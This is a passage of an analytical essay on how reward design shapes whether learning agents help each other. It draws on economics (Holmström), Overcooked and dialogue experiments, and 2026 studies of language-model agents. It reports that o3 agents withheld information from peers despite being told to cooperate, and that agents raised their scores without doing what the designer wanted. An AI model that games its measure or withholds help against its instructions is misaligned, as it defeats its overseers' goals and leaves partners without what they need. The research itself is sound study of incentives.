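It seems unfair to mark the seeker down for a wrong offer when it has stated its constraints clearly and can't search the database itself. Measuring each agent on its own part avoids this. It follows what accountants call the controllability principle, that a person's pay should depend only on what they can control.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) reinterprets the principle to mean that pay should depend on whatever measure is most informative about what the person did, even if other things affect it too. An extra measure is worth using if and only if it adds information about the person's conduct that the existing measures don't give. His example is burglary insurance. If an owner's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take, the owner should pay a fixed amount of any loss and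 the insurer should cover the rest, because the size of the loss adds no evidence about the owner's precautions beyond the break-in itself.

In that example, it is right to leave part of the outcome out of the owner's incentive. The restaurant seeker's case is different because, after a wrong offer, the final result depends heavily on whether the seeker repeats itself. The result is therefore evidence about the seeker's conduct, and a score that stops counting once the seeker has stated everything discards that evidence. A designer could instead reward the repeat directly, since the log records every act, but would have to specify in advance which repeats are useful and which only waste a turn.

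In the lecture, Holmström also warns against choosing a measure because an agent can control it well. Employees tend to like measures they can control, such as costs, but these often cover only part of what the employer wants. He illustrates the problem with two activities, e₁ and e₂. The employer values p₁e₁ + p₂e₂, but the measure records g₁e₁ + g₂e₂. If the weights in the measure differ from the employer's, rewarding the measure more strongly pushes effort towards the wrong activity, even when the measurement is perfectly accurate. For the provider, e₁ could be respecting the constraints it has heard, and e₂ could be finding out about the others. Its own measure counts only the constraints it has heard.

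Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, which checked its branch managers' sales figures daily. Some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge, which raised the managers' scores but earned the bank almost nothing. The provider in the example does nothing dishonest, but it too can raise its score, by making an offer before the seeker has finished, without producing more of what the designer wants.

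Holmström's remedy for such cases is often to weaken the reward, because people do some work without being paid for each result and may then divide their time more sensibly. This is less useful for the restaurant agents, because giving up still scores higher than repeating when all their rewards are scaled down by the same factor.

Changing what the seeker's score measures would help more. If the score depended on whether the seeker ends up with the restaurant it wanted, repeating "north" would earn it 15 points and giving up would earn 0, so it would repeat "north". The seeker would still have its own measure, which could differ from the provider's. The problem in the example therefore comes from scoring each agent on whether it did its part. Agents can have separate measures without being scored that way, as the fruit negotiation showed.

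The behaviour in the side experiment fits this account. A seeker scored on getting the right restaurant would have had a strong reason to repeat itself, but Papangelis and colleagues report that their seeker didn't do so. This suggests it was scored on its conduct, although a seeker that had not finished learning could have behaved the same way.

Scoring agents on outcomes doesn't ensure that they help each other if their scores reward different outcomes. A provider that earned a commission on expensive meals would be scored on an outcome, but it would have a reason not to ask about price. When agents have separate outcome measures, helping raises the helper's score only if the outcome it is scored on depends on the partner getting what it needs.

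### When the missing help matters

If the seeker states every constraint and both agents hear each other perfectly, neither needs to ask or repeat anything, so the lack of help does no harm.

Losing the seeker's repeats does more harm when there are more errors. Suppose the seeker states three constraints and each gets through with probability 0.9. All three get through 73% of the time (0.9³). If the seeker repeats any lost constraint once, each gets through with probability 0.99, and all three do so 97% of the time. If each constraint instead gets through with probability 0.98 on the first try, the figures are 94% and 99.9%. Repeating adds 24 percentage points in the noisier case and 6 in the other. The calculation ignores lucky guesses and assumes that a wrong offer reveals which constraint was lost. The 2019 agents made language errors, so losing the repeats could plausibly have done real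 harm to their performance.

Omissions are a little different, because a seeker scored on stating everything has a strong reason to leave nothing out. Once well trained, it should volunteer "north" whether or not the provider asks. The provider's failure to ask does the most harm when the seeker is still learning or is a person, since people aren't trained to state every constraint.

The value of the question also depends on what the seeker does after a wrong offer. The example assumed that the conversation ended there. Suppose instead that the seeker always responds to a wrong offer by saying "north", and that the provider then succeeds nine times in ten. An immediate guess is right a third of the time and earns 20. Otherwise the pair uses one more turn and earns 17 on average. The expected joint score is

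1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 17 = 18

With a persistent seeker, the pair does better when the provider guesses than it does with the 17 that comes from asking first. Asking and objecting can each make up for the absence of the other, so the greatest harm comes when both disappear. Papangelis and colleagues report that both did.

The provider may still have a reason to help by confirming what it heard, even though it has lost the reason to ask for more. Suppose it thinks it heard "north" but is only 70% sure. If its measure compares the offer with what the seeker actually said, offering at once earns 0.7 × 20 = 14 points on average. If asking "Did you say north?" raises its chance of being right to 95%, confirming first earns 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18.

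That reason to confirm disappears if the program compares the offer with the provider's own record. An offer that matches the record then earns 20 even if the record is wrong, and confirming only uses up a turn. The published definition doesn't make clear which comparison the researchers used. It refers to constraints "that the provider does mention", where "provider" is probably a slip for "seeker". A rerun that counted confirmations separately from requests for new information could settle the question. If the program used the seeker's actual words, confirmations should continue after training while requests become rare.

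### Cost, indifference and the prisoner's dilemma

In the worked example, helping lowers the helper's own score. If turns did not reduce the score, the seeker would be indifferent, scoring 20 whether it repeated itself or gave up. Economic models often assume that an indifferent worker does what the employer prefers, as Holmström does in his lecture when a worker has no reason to favour one of two tasks. This assumption may even understate people's willingness to help, since Itoh notes that workers may enjoy helping up to a point without any reward.

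A learning agent has no tendency to help when helping doesn't affect its own reward, unless its designers or earlier training supplied one. When two acts are equally good, chance errors in the agent's reward estimates decide which becomes more likely, so some training runs might produce a seeker that repeats itself and others one that doesn't. If repeating reduced the seeker's reward, well-trained seekers should stop doing it in every run. A very small reward for success would be enough to favour helping when helping is otherwise neutral, but when helping reduces the agent's reward, the reward for success must be larger than that loss.

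In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents scores higher by not helping, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both help than if neither does. The provider's question alone doesn't create such a dilemma, because it helps the seeker but lowers the provider's score, and the provider gets nothing back in that conversation.

Over many conversations, however, the two agents can end up in one. Suppose the seeker leaves out "north" in half of the conversations, and in the other half it states everything but the provider mishears. The provider can help in the first half and the seeker in the second. The averages below are by the agents' own measures. They use the scores from the worked example and compare the provider's offers with what the seeker actually said.

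| | Seeker repeats itself | Seeker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Provider asks | provider 16, seeker 19 | provider 8.5, seeker 19.5 |
| Provider offers at once | provider 17.5, seeker 9.5 | provider 10, seeker 10 |

Regardless of what the other agent does, the provider scores 1.5 points more by not asking, and the seeker scores half a point more by giving up. If each agent maximizes its own score, they therefore end up with 10 points each, although they could have had 16 and 19. The average joint score falls from 16 to 3.3.

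People who meet repeatedly can often escape such a dilemma by refusing to help a partner who hasn't helped them. In Itoh's essay, workers who can observe each other's effort may also make side agreements, and the employer can gain by allowing them. The restaurant agents had no comparable way to trade favours. They chose their acts using only the record of the current dialogue, so if a seeker gave up too early in one dialogue, the provider could not respond by withholding a question in the next.

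Even if the agents remembered each other, they would have no reason to trade help unless each could raise the other's score. If the program compares the provider's offers with the provider's own record, the provider already scores 20 in the conversations where it mishears. The seeker can't raise that score by repeating itself, so the provider has no reason to ask questions in return.

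## Does changing only who gets the credit change whether partners help?

In the worked example, the provider stopped asking questions because each question lowered its own score. An experiment can test this kind of explanation by keeping the task the same and changing only which agent collects the reward. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, did this with pairs of agents in Overcooked, a cooking game researchers often use to study coordination. The agents don't talk, but one has things the other needs and can't get itself.

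### A kitchen divided by a counter

In a layout called Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two agents. The supplier has to pass ingredients and dishes across the counter to the cook, who puts the ingredients into a pot. Each game lasts 400 steps. Delivering a soup with three onions earns 20 points, and delivering any other soup earns nothing, although the game lets the cook start cooking with only one onion.

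Untrained agents almost never complete such a long sequence by accident. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Here an ingredient placed in the pot earns 3 points, picking up a dish when one is useful earns 3, and picking up a cooked soup earns 5. Urgun and Gungor compared two ways of assigning these points. In the game's built-in version, the agent that performs the step keeps all of them, and in the other version the two agents get half each. Both versions split the delivery reward equally, so the reward of agent i is

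rᵢ = (delivery reward) / 2 + shapingᵢ

and only the second term differs. For any given behaviour, the pair's total is the same in both versions.

The agents learned with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of a common method that shifts a policy in small steps towards acts that turned out better than expected. During training, a component called the critic observes both agents and predicts each one's future reward. The program then scores each act by the reward of the agent that performed it. Many systems instead train every agent on one team reward, so it would make no difference which agent got the points. Urgun and Gungor trained each version for 409,600 steps and repeated the training five times from different random starts.

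When the shaping reward was shared, the pair earned an average of 65.6 points per game from deliveries, or a little over three proper soups. When the acting agent kept the shaping reward, the average was 0.4, or about one proper soup in fifty games.

The pair may have been cooperating on the wrong soup, although this looks like a supplier that stopped helping. In another set of runs with the built-in reward, the agents delivered 407 soups in 150 games. Every one was worthless, and all but 21 contained a single onion. The cook can't fetch an onion or a dish for itself, so the supplier must have passed both across the counter hundreds of times.

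The cook's own rewards help explain why. Leaving aside the dish and the time taken, the built-in reward gave the cook 3 + 5 = 8 points for a worthless one-onion soup and 9 + 5 + 10 = 24 points for a proper three-onion soup. Both come to 8 points per onion, so the cook gained little by waiting. With shared shaping, the cook earned 4 points per onion for the one-onion soup and about 5.7 for the three-onion soup. Sharing the credit therefore gave the cook a better reason to follow the recipe and the supplier a better reason to pass onions, and the first comparison can't separate the two effects.

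### Measuring and repairing the incentives

Urgun and Gungor's second test avoids much of this problem because it starts from a reward that they had already repaired. Their method begins with a program that checks which acts a reward encourages. The program takes a situation recorded in an earlier game and replays it twice, for one step each time. In one replay, agent i acts while its partner stands still. In the other, both stand still. The program then computes

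dᵢ = rᵢ(act) − rᵢ(stay)

This difference should be positive for a useful act, such as collecting a proper soup, and negative for a harmful one. But under the built-in reward, it was +5 for collecting a worthless soup and 0 for starting to cook an incomplete soup.

A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used these measurements to rewrite the faulty parts of the reward and tried the changes in short training runs. Urgun and Gungor then trained agents fully on each candidate and kept the reward that led to the most points from deliveries. The table shows the successive versions, with agents trained once on each at this stage.

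| Reward | d for collecting a worthless soup | Points from deliveries | Worthless soups per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for worthless soups | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for placing ingredients added | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Collecting worthless soups discouraged again | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Credit to the supplier for a proper soup added | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

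The penalties in the second row stopped the agents from making worthless soups, but the agents didn't make proper ones either. Deliveries began only after the supplier received a share of the credit for ingredients. (That version also added a small cost for holding a dish too early, so the shared credit may not deserve all of the improvement.)

When Urgun and Gungor retrained agents with the final, repaired reward from five new random starts, the agents earned 87.2 points, compared with 65.6 with the hand-written shared reward. The gap varied so much between runs that the repaired reward may not be better. It more clearly beat a reward that the same language model wrote without the measurements, with which agents earned 37.3 points.

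The method also found a misplaced reward in a foraging game where two agents must pick up each food item together. The hand-written reward gave an agent points for approaching the food nearest to itself, even when the move took the pair farther from any food they could both soon reach. The repaired reward lowered the average score for such a move from 0.056 points to −0.010 and nearly tripled the reward for approaching a common target. The share of games in which the pair collected all the food rose from 43.3% to 75.3%, although the language model had reached 52.7% without the measurements.

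### Moving the credit for one act

In the repaired kitchen reward, each ingredient that the cook places in the pot earns 4.5 points for the cook and 1.5 for the supplier. For the second test, Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 points to the cook and left the other rewards unchanged. They checked that the pair's total shaping reward for the same behaviour stayed the same.

Points from deliveries fell from about 68 to 0.4 per game, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1. The cook makes these placements and was now earning more for each one, so the shortage most likely began with the supplier. Urgun and Gungor conclude that the supplier stops providing ingredients once it gets no share of the credit for them.

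This is strong evidence that who gets the credit can determine whether one learning agent helps another, but weaker evidence that the supplier no longer had a reason to help.

### Helping that doesn't pay, and helping that the agent never learns pays

The supplier still received 10 points for every proper soup the pair delivered, and it still got credit when the cook collected one. It lost only 4.5 points of credit per soup, 1.5 for each of three onions. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, but a delivery fifty steps away would still be worth about 6 of its 10 points. Urgun and Gungor mention no penalty for passing an onion. The supplier would have earned more by helping a cook that did its part.

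The private gain from helping, Δq · V, depends on what the partner does next. Early in training, the cook rarely turns three onions into a delivered soup, so passing an onion seems to earn the supplier nothing. The 1.5 points arrive as soon as the cook puts the onion in the pot, so the supplier can learn to pass onions before the pair has ever delivered a soup.

An agent can fail to help for two reasons. The incentive may be absent, meaning that helping would not raise the agent's reward even if the partner made good use of the help. Or it may be undiscovered, when such help would raise the agent's reward but the agent hasn't learned this. The provider in the worked example had no incentive to help, because asking lowered its score even with a seeker that always answered, so further training would only make it ask less. The supplier seems to have had an incentive to help that it hadn't discovered.

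Urgun and Gungor's runs without shaping support this reading. The agents were rewarded only for delivering soup, and each received 10 points for a delivery, so their interests were identical. They earned 0.0 points in every run. A conflict of interest can't explain that failure, but an observer who saw only their behaviour might easily have mistaken it for selfishness.

Researchers have met the same difficulty when training agents to communicate. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes part of it to a joint exploration problem. A speaker gains nothing from sending informative signals until the listener responds to them, and a listener gains nothing from paying attention until the signals are informative. The paper's remedy is to bias the speaker towards sending informative signals and the listener towards paying attention to them.

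An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for the kitchen results. It would take a pair that had already learned to deliver soups, remove the supplier's 1.5 points, and continue training. If the supplier kept passing onions, the delivery reward was enough of an incentive, and the agents' original difficulty was finding it. If the supplier gradually stopped, the delivery reward was too weak or too distant to sustain the help. Urgun and Gungor did not run this test. They doubled the training time for several rewards, and the results improved for all of them, but did not extend the runs in which only the acting agent got the credit.

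The published definition of subjective success suggests that agents in the 2019 side experiment had no incentive to help each other. Without the reward formula, though, we can't rule out that they had one and didn't discover it.

### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Two studies from 2018 changed the agents' main reward instead of the credit for intermediate steps. Both trained small neural networks from scratch, without the knowledge of language that current models have, and are now mainly of historical interest. But they compare selfish and cooperative rewards within a single task.

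In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent privately valued each type of item at between 0 and 10 points. The agents took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest offer, and they earned nothing if time ran out. A selfish agent's reward was the value of the items it received. A prosocial agent's reward was the sum of both agents' values, so two prosocial agents received the same reward.

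In some versions, the agents could also exchange strings of arbitrary symbols. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them carried no penalty, they didn't bind the sender, and they could be false. In the versions compared below, the agents couldn't see each other's proposals, so they could exchange information only through these messages. The figures are the fraction of the best possible joint score that each pair achieved.

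| Reward | No communication | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The selfish agents gained nothing from the messages. They took longer to agree, 5.4 turns on average instead of 3.0, and mostly repeated a single symbol. The prosocial agents used the channel to communicate. When Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from the messages, it guessed the second agent's correctly 81% of the time and the first agent's only 26% of the time, against 20% by chance. The second agent had learned to reveal its values, and the first had learned to combine them with its own and propose a good division.

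The free messages account for only a small part of the difference between the prosocial and selfish agents. The prosocial agents scored 0.18 higher without communication and 0.24 higher with the messages. Some advantage is expected because only the prosocial agents trained on the joint score.

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They cited economic theory predicting that messages with no direct effect on payoffs carry no information once the speakers' interests differ by enough. They also suspected that the agents' lack of memory contributed, because an agent that misled its partner faced no retaliation in later games. Both explanations imply that an honest agent had nothing to gain.

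Selfish agents could still benefit from exchanging some kinds of information. Their score rose to 0.87 when they could see each other's proposals as well as the messages. Unlike a message, a proposal was binding, and its numbers already had a meaning that both agents' networks could use. The selfish agents may have failed to communicate with the free symbols because they had no reason to be honest, because they never found a common code, or both.

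Later work makes the general conclusion look too strong. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that agents with partly competing interests learned to communicate using standard learning methods, so full cooperation is not required. This was in a simpler game with one sender and one receiver, and the agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, does note a similar failure of cheap talk among self-interested agents in a different set of games.

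Agents that already share a language don't have to invent one. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models divided limited resources with and without a conversation beforehand. In the most competitive condition, talking raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. This fits the view that the agents in 2018 had difficulty partly because they had to discover a way to communicate. But language models also learn habits of cooperation from their training, which may explain some of the gain.

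In the other 2018 study, *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause was worth a positive or negative number of points to each agent. A selfish agent's reward was its own points. A prosocial agent's reward was also its own points, but only if both sides came out ahead and no other deal could improve one side's score without lowering the other's. It received a small penalty for any other deal. Either kind of agent received the same penalty for failing to agree.

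Two prosocial agents that had trained together reached agreement in 96% of negotiations and earned a combined average of 1.31 out of a possible 1.40. Two selfish agents agreed in 88% and earned 1.23. The difference is modest, probably because even a selfish negotiator needs its partner to agree, as in the fruit negotiation. Pairing a prosocial agent with a selfish one produced the highest share of good deals, at 87% compared with 82% for the prosocial pair. Sunder and colleagues found that two prosocial agents sometimes accepted a clause that harmed both, which a selfish partner would have refused.

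Selfish training did more damage when agents negotiated with partners they had not trained with. When a selfish agent trained with another selfish agent was paired with a selfish agent trained with a prosocial partner, they reached agreement only 59% of the time, and their combined score was 0.90. Sunder and colleagues also had 38 of their coworkers negotiate with the agents. The selfish agent from the selfish pair and the prosocial agent from the prosocial pair each averaged 0.58 points. Their human opponents averaged 0.44 against the selfish agent and 0.62 against the prosocial one, so in this comparison selfish training lowered the partner's score without raising the agent's own.

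### People with individual rewards

An experimenter can explain the scoring to people, but not to these agents, so people don't need thousands of attempts to learn that helping a colleague would earn them money. When a change in pay makes people help less, it is therefore less likely that they do so because they haven't discovered an incentive to help.

In *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2011) put 304 students into teams of four for a half-hour radar simulation. Each student defended one zone against enemy targets but could also destroy targets in the others' zones. The researchers gave one student on each team half of the team's work, so the other three had good reason to help. Some teams competed for a group prize of $10 per member. In the other teams, each member could earn $5 if the team won and another $5 for outscoring the person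 in the same seat on the rival team.

Members with the mixed incentive destroyed about 1.3 fewer targets in their teammates' zones, where the overall average was 4.9. They did slightly more of their own work, and did it faster, but they attacked more targets that they should have left alone. Their teams also performed worse overall, though Barnes and colleagues caution that another task might reward speed more and accuracy less.

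The mixed incentive weakened the students' reason to help but didn't remove it, because half of the prize still depended on the team. Helping declined by roughly a quarter of the average. In the kitchen, where the supplier also kept a share of the final reward, useful placements fell by about 85%. The measures aren't strictly comparable, but the students could see how a teammate's difficulties affected the team score and presumably arrived with some habit of helping, while the supplier had to learn both from its rewards.

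Barnes and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to dialogue, in which Quigley and colleagues (2007) had 60 pairs of students make decisions in a simulation. The students shared less information when all or part of their reward was individual than when it depended only on the pair. Sharing under the mixed reward did not differ significantly from sharing under the fully individual one.

Habits can also outlast the incentives that produced them, so a new reward may take time to change behaviour even in people who understand it. In a study by Johnson and colleagues (2006), summarised by Barnes and colleagues, teams that switched from competitive individual rewards to group rewards continued to cooperate little, even though the new rewards favoured cooperation.

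Workplace evidence is consistent with this when colleagues compete for promotion. In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) analysed a survey of Australian workers and found that they helped each other less and put more effort into their own work where promotion incentives were strong. Piece rates, which pay workers for their own output, appeared to have little effect on helping. In Itoh's model, α₂ is zero under piece rates and negative under competition for promotion.

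Drago and Garvey's 1993 draft of *Incentives for Helping on the Job* measured helping by asking workers whether their colleagues refused to let others use their tools or equipment. In work groups with long-serving members, the estimated chance that a worker would answer "never" was 51.5%. With a typical increase in the value of promotion, it was 41.6%, or 47.3% after allowing for the influence of supervision and varied work. These survey figures can't show that promotion incentives caused the difference, because firms that depend heavily on mutual help may choose to offer smaller prizes for promotion.

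Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, studied more directly how people withhold information. They divided 90 psychology students into groups of three and asked each group to find the culprit in a road accident. Every member received the same 19 clues, plus three that nobody else in the group had. The nine private clues together identified the culprit, and the students could tell which of their clues were private. The instructions gave half of the groups cooperative goals and the other half competitive goals.

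The competitive groups withheld more of their private clues but not significantly more of the clues that everyone had. They also reached worse decisions. A second experiment gave the same results and linked the behaviour to mistrust. The restaurant agents' learning rule has no equivalent of that motive. In a later review, Toma and Butera (2015) proposed treating information sharing in groups as strategic behaviour.

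Toma and Butera tested two possible causes of the worse decisions together and found that the difference came from members' reluctance to use what they knew to overturn their own and each other's first guesses, not from the withheld clues. Competition reduced both helping and performance, but the drop in helping did not cause the drop in performance. The same could be true of the restaurant agents.

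## Do language-model agents help when their own payoff does not reward it?

Like a person in an experiment, a language model can read the rules before it starts, but tendencies from its earlier training may affect its behaviour more than the payoff does. Two studies from 2026 gave such agents tasks in which helping a partner earned the helper nothing or lost it something. Some agents in one study withheld help even though the researchers had told them to serve the group, and some in the other helped despite instructions to maximise their own payoff.

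### Ten agents with information to share

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) puts ten copies of one language model to work in an imaginary company for twenty rounds. The agents start with different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece to another, because it keeps its own copy and there is no charge for messages.

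An agent's own payoff over the T = 20 rounds is

Rᵢ = Σₜ r · xᵢ,ₜ

where r is the $10,000 that a finished task earns and xᵢ,ₜ records whether agent i submits a task in round t. (An agent can submit both tasks at once, so x is better read as a count.) The group's payoff is the sum over all ten agents:

W = Σⱼ Rⱼ

Rᵢ includes no reward for sending information. An agent that maximised only Rᵢ would therefore have no reason to answer or refuse another agent's request, while one that maximised W would always answer. Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise W and to cooperate. The agents could see everyone's revenue on a board, but nobody told them to maximise their own.

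The claim that an agent gains nothing by withholding is most secure for a single request. The agents remember earlier rounds, so over twenty rounds one could try to hold back a piece until it got another in return, though that would still go against the instruction.

For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it is ready. A task takes two rounds, one to gather the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks. The program averaged 204, because pieces spread over time and agents already held some of what they needed. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of that total.

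| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Requests answered in normal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 65.9% |
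| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 77.0% |

(A rate above 100% means that agents also sent pieces nobody had requested.)

OpenAI's o3 did far worse than o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model. Across all eight models, the correlation between output and general ability, measured by a public leaderboard, was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to show that ability makes no difference, but ability didn't guarantee cooperation.

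### Automating one side of the exchange

When a group finishes few tasks, its agents may be refusing to share, or they may be failing to ask for the right things or forgetting to submit. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues had a program take over one side of the exchange.

When the program answered every request, the agents only had to ask and submit. Output with o3 rose from 16.9% to 94.9% of perfect play, so the model understood that part of the job. When the program instead made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, output with o3 was 15.2%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but was poor at asking, with output of 25.6% when the program answered requests and 86.4% when the program made them.

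The agents also wrote private thoughts each round, which the researchers searched for keywords. In 39.3% of o3's thoughts, they found language about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first, but they found none in those of Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no market. A keyword search can miscount, and a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its behaviour, but the gap between the models is very large.

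The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. It answered 94.6% of requests in normal play, more than any other model except Gemini-2.5-Pro, so it did not seem unwilling to share. But its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the program made the requests, which Yadav and colleagues interpret as a failure of cooperation.

The detailed figures point at least partly to a cause other than deliberate withholding. When requests were automated, o3-mini still answered 76.5% of them, but it submitted only 60.7% of the tasks that were ready, down from 95.4%. Submitting a ready task earns the agent $10,000 and requires no generosity. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's private thoughts contained the language of deliberate withholding, and those thoughts did not come only from its good runs, since the runs searched averaged just 27 finished tasks.

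The number of requests may have been the problem. The program asks every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and the list of holders grows as pieces spread. Messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. An agent with a long list of requests might overlook some, along with its own finished work. Small lapses also compound because a task needs all four pieces. If each piece arrives with probability 0.946, all four arrive 80% of the time; at 0.765, only 34% of the time. This estimate is rough because it ignores repeated requests. Yadav and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by automating the requests and limiting how many an agent receives at once.

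The same explanation works less well for o3, which submitted fewer than half of its ready tasks even in normal play. Its private thoughts are stronger evidence that it deliberately withheld information than the automation test is.

### A bonus, a protocol and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tested three changes separately. In the first, they paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 per piece, a tenth of what a task earns. In the second, they added an explicit protocol to the instructions, telling agents to request everything they need, send what others request, and submit as soon as they can. In the third, they hid the other agents' revenues. The table gives the change in finished tasks compared with normal play.

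| Model | Sharing bonus | Explicit protocol | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +190.7% | +82.6% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +74.5% | +99.3% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +46.8% | +78.0% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +20.3% | +64.4% | +113.6% |
| o3-mini | +19.6% | +25.3% | +29.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +9.6% | +20.6% | +3.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +1.1% | +2.4% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.7% | +5.9% | −15.0% |

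The bonus should matter most to an agent that is able to share but otherwise has no reason to, because even a small bonus makes sharing the better choice. With o3, the bonus raised the number of tasks the group finished from 34 to 100, which is still only half of perfect play. The percentage of requests that o3 answered rose modestly, from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the percentage of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. It isn't obvious why a bonus for sharing should also make an agent better at submitting its own work.

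The researchers expected the protocol to help models that were willing to share but carried out the task badly. However, GPT-5-mini, which they had classed as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol tells agents to send what others request, so it can correct unhelpfulness as well as poor execution without changing anyone's payoff. Some models may not have understood that a general instruction to cooperate meant answering each request.

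DeepSeek-R1 reached 82% of perfect play with the protocol while answering only 57% of requests. An agent that asks three colleagues for the same piece needs only one reply, so the answer rate is a poor measure of helpfulness when agents send many duplicate requests.

Hiding the scores had mixed effects, and the cause is unclear because the researchers also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell, but the drop is within the variation between runs.

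### Newer models that share unprompted

All eight of those models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen newer models without asking them to cooperate. Five copies of the same model each tried to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test a limited number of inputs, and its score depended only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but did not describe the other agents or tell agents to post.

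Many agents posted messages anyway. When all five agents had the same functions and could test eight inputs per function, GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages per run in total, Gemini 4 Argon agents 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol agents 28. GPT-6 Luna and three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) posted nothing. Models that did better alone tended to post more, which at first looks like the opposite of o3's result.

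In this task, however, sharing could raise an agent's own score. Agents with the same functions could use one another's data, and the Argon agents' average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, out of a maximum of 1. Agents also posted less when the exchange was less useful. In runs where each agent could test sixteen inputs per function, Sol agents posted about the same number of messages before first reading one from a peer, whether or not they had functions in common. After that, they posted 31.8 messages per run when they had all eight functions in common and 7.7 when they had none. This is better evidence that newer models help when they get something useful in return than that they help when they get nothing.

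Nobody had asked for anything on the board, so silence there does not amount to a refusal either. In another version, Eichhorn and colleagues replaced the board with a file in which a fictitious agent requested data. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the request and none replied. Some agents running Claude Fable 5.1 described it as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy, which is a reasonable view of an unexplained file.

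Payoffs also seem to matter more to models that reason at length before answering. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told agents to pursue their own long-term interest in a game where a donor can give something up to benefit a stranger it will never meet again. When nobody else could learn what the donor did, donating brought no return. Reasoning models generally did not donate in that case, but did when public gossip made a good reputation valuable. Chat models sometimes donated even without gossip. GPT-4o Mini did so 36% of the time, although two other chat models never did. A stronger model may therefore look more or less cooperative depending on what the task rewards.

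### Giving up a reward to protect a partner

In Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, an agent has to give something up to help. Two agents each have a case with several options. Each option shows its value in points, but one is secretly unsafe. Suppose the partner's options are worth 11, 10, 7 and 5 points, and the 11-point option is unsafe. The partner should choose the 10-point option but cannot see the danger. The agent can pay a fee, k, to look up which option is unsafe and post a warning, or spend the turn answering an easy question about its own case.

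A correct answer to the easy question earns 0.35, and choosing the best safe option in one's own case earns 0.15. If both agents choose correctly, there is also a team reward. In the main test of incentives, this team reward is worth 1 in total and the agent receives a share of it, α. A script plays the partner and always does its part. The agent's own final choice is therefore correct whatever it does, and the team succeeds only if the agent looks up the danger. Its two possible payoffs are

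look up the danger: 0.15 + α − k

answer the easy question: 0.15 + 0.35

These are equal when

α = 0.35 + k

Every term in Holmström's condition has a known value in this example. With a fee of 0.10, an agent gains from helping only if its share is above 0.45. At a share of 0.40, it gets 0.45 for helping and 0.50 for answering its own question, so helping loses it 0.05. At a share of 0.50, it gets 0.55 for helping, a gain of 0.05. At either share, the lookup gives the pair the team reward of 1 and the partner's 0.15, and loses them the 0.10 fee and the 0.35 the agent could have earned, for a net gain of 0.70.

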